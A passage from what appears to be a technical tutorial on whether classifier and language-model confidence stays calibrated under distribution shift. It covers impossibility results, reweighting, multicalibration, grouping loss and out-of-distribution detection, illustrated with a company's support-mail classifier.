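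which is ECE without the bins. In their construction the judge gives half of the answers a score of 1/4 and the other half a score of 3/4. On the familiar task, those are also the shares of correct answers at each score, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. On two new tasks, A and B, the judge gives the same scores equally often. Task A keeps the relation between score and correctness, and task B reverses it. With 400 answers per task, the counts are:

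| Task | Correct among 200 scored 1/4 | Correct among 200 scored 3/4 | Share correct overall | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50 | 150 | 1/2 | 0 |
| New task A | 50 | 150 | 1/2 | 0 |
| New task B | 150 | 50 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For task B, the error is

$$\tfrac12\left|\tfrac34-\tfrac14\right|+\tfrac12\left|\tfrac14-\tfrac34\right|=\tfrac12$$

Someone who sees only the scores and the overall share of correct answers cannot tell task A from task B. Afrin and Shihab prove that calibration error is at least the gap between the average score and the share correct. In both tasks the average score and the share correct are 1/2, so this lower bound is zero.

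A partial reversal is just as undetectable as a complete one. If the relation reverses for a share $\lambda$ of the answers at each score, the calibration error is $\lambda/2$, so the same scores and the same share of correct answers are compatible with any error from 0 to 1/2. A partial reversal might arise, for example, if a judge favours assured wording. Such a judge would do well on ordinary trivia if assured answers there tend to be right, but badly on questions about popular misconceptions, where the assured answer is often wrong.

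A more ambitious method could examine the new text itself as well as the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that this cannot help in general, using an even simpler example. Suppose that every new message reads "I have a problem with the charge" and that the classifier picks billing. In one possible world this is right 1/4 of the time, and in another it is right 3/4 of the time. A recalibration method that uses only labelled familiar mail and unlabelled new mail receives identical data in both worlds, so it must produce the same confidence $q$ in both. Its calibration errors are $|q-1/4|$ and $|q-3/4|$. By the triangle inequality,

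$$\left|q-\tfrac14\right|+\left|q-\tfrac34\right|\;\ge\;\tfrac12$$

so at least one of the errors is 1/4 or more. Without further assumptions, then, no method that uses only unlabelled target text can guarantee a calibration error below 1/4.

The number 1/4 comes from the two frequencies in the example. If the classifier is always wrong in one world and always right in the other, the same argument gives a limit of 1/2. A method can meet that limit by ignoring the data and reporting 0.5 for everything, so in the worst case unlabelled text does not help.

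The obstacle also affects methods that return a set of labels guaranteed to contain the right one with, say, 90% probability. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves that, without labelled target data or assumptions about the shift, sets with this guarantee are essentially uninformative in the worst case.

### Reweighting the familiar text

The impossibility proof depends on the freedom to choose any $P_t(Y\mid X)$. Covariate shift removes that freedom, and the company can then work out its accuracy on new mail from old labels. The method is importance weighting, which counts each familiar message in proportion to how much more common its kind is in the new mail:

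$$w(x)=\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}$$

Let $\ell(f(X),Y)$ be any quantity that depends on the confidence and on whether the answer was right, such as the squared error in the Brier score. Its average on the new mail is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_t[\ell(f(X),Y)]&=\sum_x p_t(x)\sum_y P_t(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\\
&=\sum_x p_t(x)\sum_y P_s(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\\
&=\sum_x p_s(x)\,w(x)\sum_y P_s(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\\
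&=\mathbb{E}_s[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)]
\end{aligned}$$

The second line replaces $P_t(y\mid x)$ with $P_s(y\mid x)$, which requires that the probability of each label given the full input has not changed. The classifier's answer depends only on the input, so its chance of being right on any given message then stays the same. The third line divides by $p_s(x)$, which requires overlap, meaning that every message that can occur in the new mail must also have been possible in the old. If both conditions hold and the company knows the exact weights, it can find the recalibration with the lowest Brier score on the new mail without labelling any of it.

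Single-issue messages make up 75% of the 100 messages with a confidence of 0.9 but only 25% of such messages in the new mail, so each gets a weight of 1/3. Messages with several issues rise from 25% to 75%, so each gets a weight of 3. The weighted number of right answers is 72 × 1/3 + 18 × 3 = 78 out of 100, which matches the accuracy on the new mail. Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, because a few messages now count for a lot. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$. It is about 43 here, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 43 labelled messages from the new mail.

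For real text, meeting one condition makes the other harder to meet. As the company takes more of each message into account, it becomes more plausible that the correct label stays the same, but less likely that the old mail contained anything similar. If it describes messages only by their length, the old and new mail overlap a lot, but the right department for a 40-word message may well have changed. Arora, Huang and He could separate film reviews from Yelp reviews almost perfectly by their words, so the two sets overlap little when described that way. Afrin and Shihab met the same problem in their tests on eight language tasks, where weighting made practically no difference.

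Under label shift, the weights are $P_t(K)/P_s(K)$ instead. Researchers can estimate the new label frequencies from unlabelled text, but again only with an assumption about which labels can occur. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) assumes that every class in the target also appears in the source. The company's new mail violates this assumption because some messages fit no existing label.

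### Calibration in several domains at once

Another approach is to look for a classifier that relies only on features whose relation to the label is stable. Even if such features exist, it may be impossible to identify them from the available data. In an example from *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024), either of two features could be the stable one, and no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data can show which. Labelled data from several sources can help, because any feature whose relation to the label differs between sources can be ruled out.

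*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposes calibration as the test of whether a classifier will generalize to new domains. Suppose a classifier gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of being ill. In one hospital 85% of these patients are ill, and in another 95%. If the two groups are equally large, the classifier looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. But the features that led to the 0.9 are evidently related to illness differently in each hospital, so there is little reason to trust the number in a third.

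Now suppose the classifier is calibrated in every hospital, or more generally in every domain $e$. Here $Y$ is the binary label itself (ill or not), and $f(X)$ is the probability that it equals 1. Then, for every score $\alpha$ that occurs in both of two domains $e$ and $e'$,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=\alpha,e]=\alpha=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=\alpha,e']$$

so the relation between output and label is stable across these domains. Wald and colleagues also prove a converse. If the relation is stable, a single recalibration function makes the classifier calibrated in all the domains at once, without increasing its squared error in any of them. Calibration then extends to any mixture of the domains, because averaging $\alpha$ with $\alpha$ gives $\alpha$. This covers a new hospital only if its patients are such a mixture.

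To go further, Wald and colleagues assume a specific model of the data. Each case has a label of 0 or 1 and two groups of features, all normally distributed given the label. The stable features have the same distribution in every domain, with means $\pm\mu/2$ for the two labels and covariance $\Sigma$. The spurious features, $d$ in number, have means $\pm\mu_i/2$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$ that vary with the domain $i$. A linear classifier puts weights $u$ on the stable features and $v$ on the spurious ones. In each domain, the log-odds of label 1 then rise linearly with the weighted sum of the features. If the classifier is calibrated everywhere, the slope must be the same everywhere:

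$$\frac{u^\top\mu+v^\top\mu_i}{u^\top\Sigma u+v^\top\Sigma_i v}=t\qquad\text{for every domain } i$$

Each domain adds one equation that the same weights must satisfy. Setting $v=0$ always works, because the domain then drops out of the formula. Wald and colleagues prove that nothing else works if there are more than $2d$ domains in general position. General position means that, for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors formed by appending a 1 to $\Sigma_i x+\mu_i$ span all $d+1$ dimensions. This condition fails only for exceptional combinations of domains. A linear classifier that is calibrated in all of these domains therefore ignores the spurious features and remains calibrated in every other domain of the same kind.

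The theorem assumes that the features are normally distributed, the classifier is linear, there are no hidden variables, the label frequencies are the same everywhere, and data is unlimited. It also requires many domains. With 100 spurious features, the company would need labelled mail from more than 200 sources. Wald and colleagues regard the theory as motivation for their method, not a full justification.

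The method, CLOvE, adds the calibration error in each training domain to the training loss. They tested it on datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, and compared it with a simpler correction that recalibrates the finished model on pooled data from all domains. These are their accuracies for models with ordinary training:

| Dataset | What they measured | Original | Pooled recalibration | CLOvE |
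|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW (satellite images) | Worst region, later years | 32.6% | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | Unseen hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Accuracy across groups | 63.7% | 77.0% | 80.4% |

The gains are large, but they are in accuracy. The theory is about calibration error on new domains, which the results don't include. CivilComments, the only text dataset in the table, asks whether a comment is toxic, and its domains are the demographic groups that comments mention. The same groups occur in training and testing, so the result is weak evidence about text from a new source. Pooled recalibration alone, which doesn't use the domains, achieved 13.3 of the 16.7 points gained on CivilComments.

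### Calibration within overlapping groups

Hospitals are separate groups that someone has already defined. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced a more demanding requirement called multicalibration, under which a model must be calibrated within each of a large collection of groups that may overlap. For the company, the groups might be long messages, messages about billing, messages with several issues, and every combination of these. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, write the condition as

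$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f(X))\,h(X)\mid f(X)]=0\qquad\text{for every } h\in\mathcal{H}$$

If $h$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, this is ordinary calibration within the group. But $h$ can also be a weight that varies from message to message, and this links the idea to distribution shift. Suppose that $\mathcal{H}$ contains the importance weight $w$ and that labels given the full input are unchanged. Then

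$$\mathbb{E}_t[Y-f(X)\mid f(X)=p]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_s[w(X)(Y-f(X))\mid f(X)=p]}{\mathbb{E}_s[w(X)\mid f(X)=p]}=0$$

so the model is calibrated on the new text as well. Importance weighting requires a sample of the new text to estimate $w$. Here nobody needs to know the new text in advance, as long as its weight function is somewhere in the collection. In the example with 100 messages, a multicalibrated classifier would give single-issue messages a confidence of 0.96 and the others 0.72, and no change in the mix of the two could then upset its calibration.

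The best-known result of this kind, by Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) in *Universal adaptability*, concerns estimating the average outcome in a new population by averaging a model's predictions. They require the model's errors to average to nearly zero under each weight function in a collection, a weaker condition known as multiaccuracy. They prove that the estimate is then almost as good as one obtained by reweighting for that particular population. The extra error is at most the remaining multiaccuracy error plus a term for how badly the collection approximates the true shift. Their theorem assumes covariate shift and does not establish calibration at each level of confidence.

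They tested the idea by predicting deaths within 15 years from health surveys. The death rate was 27.7% in the source survey and 17.6% in the target. Using the source rate to estimate the target rate gave an error of 10.1 points. The error was 2.4 points with reweighting, 1.1 with an ordinary random forest, and 0.5 with the same forest after multicalibration. A second experiment, on voter turnout, shows how much the choice of groups matters. A model multicalibrated with decision trees did well when a decision tree had also generated the shift, but made considerable errors when the shift came from a logistic model.

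Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to conditional shift by letting the weights depend on the label as well as the input. If the collection of weights contains the ratio $p_t(x,y)/p_s(x,y)$ for every target of interest, a multicalibrated model is calibrated on all of them. They also prove that this is equivalent to the stability that Wald and colleagues seek, and that checking it on the pooled source data is enough. The true probability $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ always satisfies the condition when the weights depend only on the input, but a useful model may not exist when they can also depend on the label. With a careless choice such as $h(x,y)=y$, together with ordinary calibration, only a model that is never wrong can satisfy the condition. In Afrin and Shihab's example, no single recalibration of the scores can work for both task A and task B.

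### What the assumptions mean for real text

Without new labels, the company can check overlap only roughly, since the words that separate two bodies of text may have no bearing on the label. It cannot check at all whether the relationship between input and label has stayed the same. That assumption is especially doubtful for text because writers leave out what they expect the reader to know. A customer who complains about "the charge" knows which product is meant, but the complaint may not include that information. Adding the order history to the input could turn this conditional shift into a covariate shift, since the history would show which product the customer bought. But inputs showing the new product would then have no counterpart in the old data, so overlap would fail.

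Multicalibration is more practical when the company can identify likely changes in advance, such as longer messages or more returns, and has enough labelled examples of each group. It offers no guarantee for a group that is absent from the familiar mail. Label shift is a plausible assumption for a seasonal rise in returns, but less so after a product launch, because a launch changes both what people ask for and how they ask.

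Pretraining on a wide range of text may provide some of this protection. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the confidence. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated on four question-answering datasets when they answered in a word or a sentence. They suggest this is because a model that was right only 60% of the time at 70% confidence could lower its training loss with a simple adjustment, which training should already have made. To apply this explanation to each dataset separately, they assume that the dataset resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining text, so it gives no assurance about text unlike anything in pretraining. They also found that instruction tuning with reinforcement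 learning and step-by-step reasoning both disrupt the calibration, and most deployed chat models use one or both.

Calibration may still hold without a guarantee. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a calibration method on mathematics problems in languages other than those used to fit it, and notes that this change voids the method's guarantee. The method's calibration error was still lower than that of raw token probabilities (0.08 against 0.14). Such results are useful evidence about similar changes of language, but they cannot rule out a reversal like the one on task B.

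A few labels from the new text are enough to distinguish task A from task B with high accuracy, which no amount of unlabelled text could do. Suppose someone checks 20 random answers from the new task and counts how often the score points the right way, meaning that an answer scored 3/4 is correct or one scored 1/4 is incorrect. The expected count is 15 on task A and 5 on task B, so choosing the task by majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

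## What a model misses when it relies on few features of the text

A classifier computes its confidence from a limited set of features of a message, so it gives two messages with the same features the same confidence, however much they differ otherwise. This does no harm if the ignored differences don't affect whether the answer is right. If they do, a change in the mix of messages (a covariate shift) can change how likely each label is given the features (a conditional shift), even though the correct label for every message stays the same.

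### Ignored features that have no bearing on the label

A model can ignore background features, such as the topic of a review, without harm because they cancel out of the label probabilities. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* includes a simulation with an exact formula for every probability, which makes the cancellation easy to follow.

Each example in the simulation is a list of 200 numbers with a variance of 1, and there are two equally common classes. The semantic numbers average +1 in class 1 and −1 in class 0, while the background numbers average 0 in both. Write $s$ for the set of semantic numbers and $b$ for the set of background numbers. The log-odds of class 1 compare two normal densities:

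$$\log\frac{p(1\mid x)}{p(0\mid x)}=\sum_{j\in s}\Bigl[\tfrac12(x_j+1)^2-\tfrac12(x_j-1)^2\Bigr]+\sum_{j\in b}\Bigl[\tfrac12x_j^2-\tfrac12x_j^2\Bigr]=2\sum_{j\in s}x_j$$

Every background number contributes the same amount to both densities, so it drops out, and the confidence cannot respond to any change in it.

Arora and colleagues used this confidence as one detector of unfamiliar examples and the exact density $p(x)$ as another. To create a background shift, they added the same constant to every background number. For a semantic shift, they kept 40 semantic numbers but varied how many of them the familiar and unfamiliar examples shared. Density detected unfamiliar examples better as the background shift grew, but confidence did not. Under semantic shift, confidence generally did better than density. Both detectors were almost perfect when the two sets of semantic numbers did not overlap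 and no better than chance when the sets were identical.

If each example has 40 semantic and 160 background numbers, its average squared distance from the centre of its class is 200. Adding 0.5 to every background number or replacing half of the semantic numbers with others raises this average to 240, so the two shifts are equal in size. By a normal approximation, density detects either shift with an AUROC of about 0.90. Confidence detects the semantic shift with an AUROC of about 0.99 and the background shift with exactly 0.50.

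Even with an AUROC of 0.99, the confidences are not usable as probabilities. The semantic shift lowers the typical log-odds from 80 to 40, but both values give a confidence that rounds to 100%. A company that forwarded every message with a confidence above 0.9 would forward nearly all the examples, both familiar and unfamiliar.

Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern in real text. They padded film reviews with 25 to 200 words of unrelated text, taken from Wikipedia for the familiar set and from online comments for the unfamiliar one. A language model's estimate of $p(x)$ was more sensitive to the amount of padding than a classifier's confidence was. When they instead removed news categories from the training data, the classifier's confidence was more sensitive than the estimate of $p(x)$.

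However, the derivation describes the true $p(k\mid x)$, which a trained classifier only approximates. The features the classifier drops may not be the ones that cancel.

### Ignored features that affect whether the answer is right

Suppose the company's classifier recognises returns by a few keywords, such as "refund" and "send back". Some customers who use these words are asking to return something. Others mention a return they have already made and often want something else. The classifier does not use the features that distinguish the two kinds of message, so it labels both as returns with a confidence of 0.85. It is right about 95% of the direct requests and 55% of the other messages. If direct requests make up 75% of these messages, the classifier is calibrated:

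$$0.75\times0.95+0.25\times0.55=0.85$$

After the product launch, more customers are writing for a second or third time, and direct requests fall to 20%:

$$0.20\times0.95+0.80\times0.55=0.63$$

The confidence is still 0.85, but accuracy has dropped by 22 points. The rules for which message belongs to which department have not changed. The keywords and confidence values may also occur exactly as often as before, in which case no method that uses only these features could detect the difference.

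If $s$ is the share of direct requests, confidence exceeds accuracy by $0.4\,(0.75-s)$. Depending on the mix, the classifier can be overconfident by up to 30 percentage points or underconfident by up to 10. Lowering the confidence to 0.63 would correct the average for the new mail, but it would be too low for direct requests and too high for the rest. Multicalibration would require a separate confidence for each kind, which this classifier cannot give because none of its features distinguishes the two.

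Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study the part of a model's error that comes from such hidden differences, known as the grouping loss. For the Brier score, it is the missing-information term in the decomposition given earlier: the variance, among inputs with the same confidence, of the chance $r(x)$ that the answer to $x$ is right. In their medical example, a calibrated model gives a group of people a 0.6 probability of cancer, and 60% of them have it. But the group might contain one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. For the messages with a confidence of 0.85, the grouping loss on the familiar mail is

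$$0.75\times(0.95-0.85)^2+0.25\times(0.55-0.85)^2=0.03$$

Nobody can usually observe $r(x)$ for a single message, so the company cannot compute this number directly. It can, however, divide the messages into groups $R$ and measure the accuracy in each. By the law of total variance, among messages with the same confidence,

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[r\mid R]\bigr)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(r\mid R)\bigr]$$

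The first term on the right depends only on the group accuracies. Since the second cannot be negative, the first is a lower bound on the grouping loss. (The estimation method in *Beyond calibration* also corrects for small samples and for binning, which lumps different confidences together and so inflates the variance.)

The share of the grouping loss that this method detects depends on the choice of groups. Suppose the company splits the messages with a confidence of 0.85 into halves by length, and indirect messages make up 10% of the shorter half and 40% of the longer half. The accuracies are then 91% and 79%, and the lower bound is $0.06^2=0.0036$, about an eighth of the true value. A small estimate may therefore result from a poor choice of groups rather than a small loss. Using this method, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in pretrained image and language models, particularly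 under distribution shift.

A language model answering factual questions can have the same problem. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked the open model Mistral-7B when each of about 5,000 people was born. They measured confidence by how much repeated answers to the same question agreed. Over the whole set, confidence was close to accuracy. Calibration was also satisfactory for American and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. This difference was barely visible in the overall figures. Miscalibration accounted for 0.013 of the Brier score of 0.114, and the estimated grouping loss for only 0.002. Someone who validated the model on this set and then used it mainly for questions about Indian and Chinese people would get much worse calibration, although the questions have exactly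 the same form.

### Features that stop predicting the label

A classifier can also learn a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The standard example is word overlap in inference tasks, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In common training sets, the second sentence is more likely to follow from the first if the two share many words. But "the author thanked the editor" does not follow from "the editor thanked the author", even though the two contain the same words.

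Suppose a model relies on word overlap alone, and the second sentence follows from the first in 90% of the training pairs with high overlap. The model answers "follows" with a confidence of 0.9 for every such pair, and it is calibrated on text from the same source. HANS, a test set generated from templates, contains pairs with high overlap where the second sentence does not follow. On those pairs the model would still be 90% confident and would always be wrong. The calculation is the same as for the refund keywords, except that here the cases the model gets wrong go from 10% of the high-overlap pairs in training to all of these HANS pairs.

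Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the inference dataset MNLI and tested whether low confidence would flag the HANS pairs. The AUROC was 0.55, close to guessing. Confidence did no better (0.553) on pairs made contradictory by replacing a word with its antonym. They argue that the model stays confident because the spurious feature is still prominent in the new examples, even though it is no longer informative. A language model's estimate of $p(x)$, which also responds to the unusual templates in HANS, separated HANS from MNLI with an AUROC of 0.983.

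Word overlap does not fit well into either the background or the semantic category. It is related to the label in the training data, so a classifier can learn to use it, but the relation does not hold in the test data. Arora and colleagues count HANS as a background shift because of its templates. On the Yelp reviews, also a background shift, RoBERTa's confidence stayed high and its answers were mostly right. A company that sees an AUROC near 0.5 therefore needs labels to determine whether its classifier is ignoring an irrelevant change or being misled by a spurious feature.

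### Why a cat-dog classifier may be sure about an airplane

Every input discussed so far has had a correct label among those the classifier can assign. Li and colleagues consider inputs that have no such label, and argue that nothing in training requires a classifier to learn the features that would identify them. To distinguish cats from dogs, a network needs only the features on which cats and dogs differ. An airplane looks like neither animal, but it may happen to have one of these features, and the network may then classify it as a cat with high confidence.

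The formula for two equally common classes shows how this can happen:

$$p(\text{cat}\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid\text{cat})}{p(x\mid\text{cat})+p(x\mid\text{dog})}$$

The confidence depends only on the ratio of the two densities. If the image has a density of $10^{-200}$ among cats and $10^{-203}$ among dogs, the confidence is 99.9%, although the image would be extremely unusual in either class. That confidence is reasonable if the image shows a cat or a dog, but the formula doesn't test whether it does. In one of the paper's experiments, a small network trained on photographs of cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with nearly the same confidence it gave to real trucks.

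A natural response is to look at the network's internal features instead of its output. The usual method is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x)=\min_k\,(h(x)-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_k)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of features the network passes to its last layer, $\mu_k$ is their average for class $k$ in the training data, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance within classes. Dividing by the covariance gives the same deviation more weight in directions where familiar inputs vary little. An input far from every class average counts as unfamiliar.

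Li and colleagues identify two reasons why detecting unfamiliar inputs from a network's features can fail. Sometimes the features are **indistinguishable** because the network never learned any that separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. When they trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, the features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. In other cases the network has learned useful features, but **irrelevant** ones obscure the differences in them. Suppose there are 200 independent features with a variance of 1, and unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones by one standard deviation in 10 of them. A distance computed from those 10 features has an AUROC of about 0.87. A distance computed from all 200 has an AUROC of about 0.63, because random variation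 in the other 190 hides most of the difference.

To measure the two problems separately, the researchers used information that no real detector would have. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images and tested it on further images of both kinds. Its AUROC, $A_{\max}$, serves as the ceiling for any method that uses these features. They also computed the Mahalanobis distance from a selected subset of feature directions, using the unfamiliar images to find the number of directions that worked best. If $A$ is the AUROC with all features and $A_{\text{sel}}$ the AUROC after selection, the shortfall splits into three parts:

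$$1-A=\underbrace{(1-A_{\max})}_{\text{indistinguishable}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{sel}}-A)}_{\text{irrelevant}}+\underbrace{(A_{\max}-A_{\text{sel}})}_{\text{other}}$$

In a made-up example where $A$ is 0.75, $A_{\text{sel}}$ is 0.87 and $A_{\max}$ is 0.92, indistinguishable features would account for 0.08 of the 0.25 shortfall, irrelevant features for 0.12, and other causes for 0.05.

In four networks trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, selecting features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. In the two that were vision transformers, whose design is related to that of language models, selection closed nearly all of the gap between the ordinary distance and the ceiling. But the 32 feature directions that helped most with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on two other sets. Selecting features in advance therefore requires knowing what kind of unfamiliar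 input will arrive.

The ceiling is an estimate, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find. Some of the error that the paper calls irreducible may therefore be reducible. The split also comes only from images, although the paper includes a separate language test of confidence scores. Text classifiers usually start from a model that learned to predict words in a very wide range of documents, which requires far more features than telling a few labels apart. Whether they have the same problem depends on how many of those features remain after fine-tuning.

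### Whether fine-tuning discards useful features

Two papers compared how well RoBERTa's features detect unfamiliar text before and after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) averaged results over four background shifts and four shifts to new classes. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) examined nine pairs of datasets. Both scored texts by Mahalanobis distance and set the threshold so that 95% of familiar texts pass. The table gives the share of unfamiliar texts that also pass, so lower is better. For the second paper, the fine-tuned figure is the best result from three training methods.

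| Change in the text | Source | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, average of four pairs | Chen, Yang and colleagues | 29.9% | 81.0% |
| Background, IMDb to SST-2 film reviews | Uppaal and colleagues | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| Different task, newsgroup posts to RTE | Uppaal and colleagues | 0.0% | 24.8% |
| New classes, average of four datasets | Chen, Yang and colleagues | 70.7% | 33.9% |
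| New classes, unseen news categories | Uppaal and colleagues | 93.9% | 46.7% |

Fine-tuning makes the features much worse at detecting text from another source but much better at detecting new classes from the same source. For unseen news categories, AUROC rose from 0.550 to 0.877.

The geometry of the features helps explain the trade-off. In the pretrained model, all newsgroup posts lie close together, whatever their topic. Uppaal and colleagues measured an average angle of only 1.5 degrees between the centres of the classes. Text from another source forms a separate cluster, which makes it easy to detect, but new classes from the same source fall into the same cluster as the old ones. After one pass of fine-tuning through the training data, the angle between class centres was about 91 degrees. This leaves room for new classes to separate from the old ones, but text from other sources tends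 to fall between the class clusters it most resembles. Longer training made text from other sources harder to detect. With one of the three methods, the AUROC for detecting RTE fell from 0.955 after one pass to 0.919 after ten.

To look for the lost features, Chen, Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on RoBERTa's features at several points during fine-tuning on SST-2. They tested how well it could identify a sentence's length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Both became harder to identify as the model's accuracy on SST-2's film reviews rose, and over the same period the model got worse at detecting IMDb reviews. Length is an obvious clue here, because IMDb reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 reviews average 19.

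These declines happened together, which does not prove that one caused the other. To test this further, the researchers tried to protect the pretrained features. The most effective method was to train only the output layer first and then the whole network. It reduced the share of undetected background shifts from 81.0% to 60.3%, which supports their explanation, but 60.3% is still twice the pretrained model's share. The same method raised the share of undetected new classes from 33.9% to 41.6%. Training only an output layer and leaving the pretrained network unchanged is not a good alternative either, since Uppaal and colleagues got 61% accuracy that way and 86% with full fine-tuning.

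The experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning discards features useful for detection. They are much weaker evidence about confidence, because a feature can reveal where a text came from without affecting whether the answer is right. A sentiment classifier that no longer represents length has lost an easy way to tell IMDb from SST-2, but probably little that it needs to judge a review. Losing word order is more worrying, because a classifier would then have to rely on word overlap to judge whether "the author thanked the editor" follows from "the editor thanked the author".

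### Whether larger models keep more

These results describe small models, and the evidence on whether larger ones do better is mixed. Arora and colleagues found that the confidence of a version of RoBERTa about three times as large distinguished Yelp reviews from IMDb reviews much better, and speculated that the larger model keeps some background features. Its detection of new news categories hardly changed. When Chen, Yang and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, the larger RoBERTa missed more background shifts. The share it failed to detect rose from 29.9% to 58.7% before fine-tuning and from 81.0% to 83.3% after it. The two papers used different scores and datasets, so a larger model may make more use of background features in its output even if the distance between its features is a worse way to detect unfamiliar text.

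Larger models did better in experiments that covered a wider range of sizes. Cho, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, tested six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They trained each model on some categories of banking requests and used the remaining categories as unfamiliar text. When they trained only an output layer and left the rest of the model unchanged, the AUROC rose from 0.730 for the smallest model to 0.891 for GPT-J. The larger model's pretrained features were therefore more useful for detecting unfamiliar text.

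The method of fine-tuning also matters. On the same test, GPT-J had an AUROC of 0.937 when every parameter was updated and 0.958 with LoRA. LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them, which here amounted to only 0.1% of the model's size. We would expect this result if full fine-tuning overwrites useful features. But on an easier test with requests from outside the training domains, the smallest GPT-2 did better with full fine-tuning (0.968) than with LoRA (0.950). Cho and colleagues also warn that even large models remain vulnerable to unfamiliar requests that closely resemble familiar ones, and suggest that the models may be relying on particular words as shortcuts.

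Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, extended the comparison to LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, distances between features detected text from other datasets with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. For detecting unseen categories of banking requests, the angle between feature vectors gave an AUROC of 0.891 with the smallest model and 0.956 with the largest. Fine-tuning the smallest model raised its AUROC to 0.964, slightly above that of the largest model without fine-tuning.

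After this fine-tuning, the model could still detect text from other datasets. Its AUROC for detecting text unlike the film reviews in SST-2 was 0.990 before fine-tuning and 0.993 after. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which was to write the name of the label and so resembled the pretraining task. When they replaced the model's output layer with an ordinary classifier, detection got worse, as it had in RoBERTa. Size alone therefore does not preserve the features. The researchers also used LoRA, which may have helped to preserve them.

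Another way to retain the pretrained features is to keep the original model. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares the probabilities that a fine-tuned Llama or Mistral model and its pretrained version assign to the same text. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the pretrained model supplies broad prior knowledge about unfamiliar text. It also repeats earlier findings that large language models can detect such text without fine-tuning and that fine-tuning on familiar text can further improve detection.

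A model's features can contain a distinction that its confidence does not reflect. In distinguishing newsgroup posts from text in other datasets, the features of the unmodified 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave an AUROC of 0.998, while the probabilities it assigned to the label names gave 0.441, worse than guessing. Much of the gap arose because the model had not yet learned to answer with a label name, and fine-tuning raised the AUROC from the label probabilities to 0.959.

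The company can check whether the model's internal features distinguish direct requests from mentions of an earlier return. It would label a few hundred of the messages that got a confidence of 0.85 and train a simple classifier on those features to tell the two kinds apart. If the classifier works on further messages, the features contain the distinction, and with enough labelled answers of each kind the company could replace 0.85 with 0.95 for one and 0.55 for the other. If even a flexible classifier fails, adjusting the scores will not help, and the company needs either more information about each customer or a model that represents the difference.

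## Measuring calibration on text from elsewhere

To check whether a confidence of 0.9 still means 90% accuracy on mail about the new product, the company has to label a sample of that mail and count the correct answers. The result depends on which text the company decides beforehand to use and how it decides to group the predictions.

### Setting up the comparison

The company should first freeze everything that produces the confidence: the model, the prompt if there is one, and any temperature, which it should fit only on familiar mail. Fitting the temperature on the new mail would instead measure how well the company could correct the scores once it had labels. When Desai and Durrett fine-tuned RoBERTa on the sentence-continuation dataset SWAG, the best temperature was 1.10 for SWAG but 2.77 for HellaSWAG. Using the SWAG temperature on HellaSWAG lowered ECE only from 11.93% to 11.22%.

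The next step is to choose the new text. One option is to train on all available domains except one, test on that one, and repeat for every domain. The labels and the task stay the same, so a drop in performance probably comes from the topic or style. A second option is to test on a different benchmark, which changes several things at once. This is closer to real use, but the results are harder to interpret. A third option is to corrupt familiar text in a controlled way, for example by adding typos. Each question keeps its correct answer, and the company can compare the model's confidence in the same item before and after. But real mail rarely changes in only one way, so a corruption test mostly helps to find causes.

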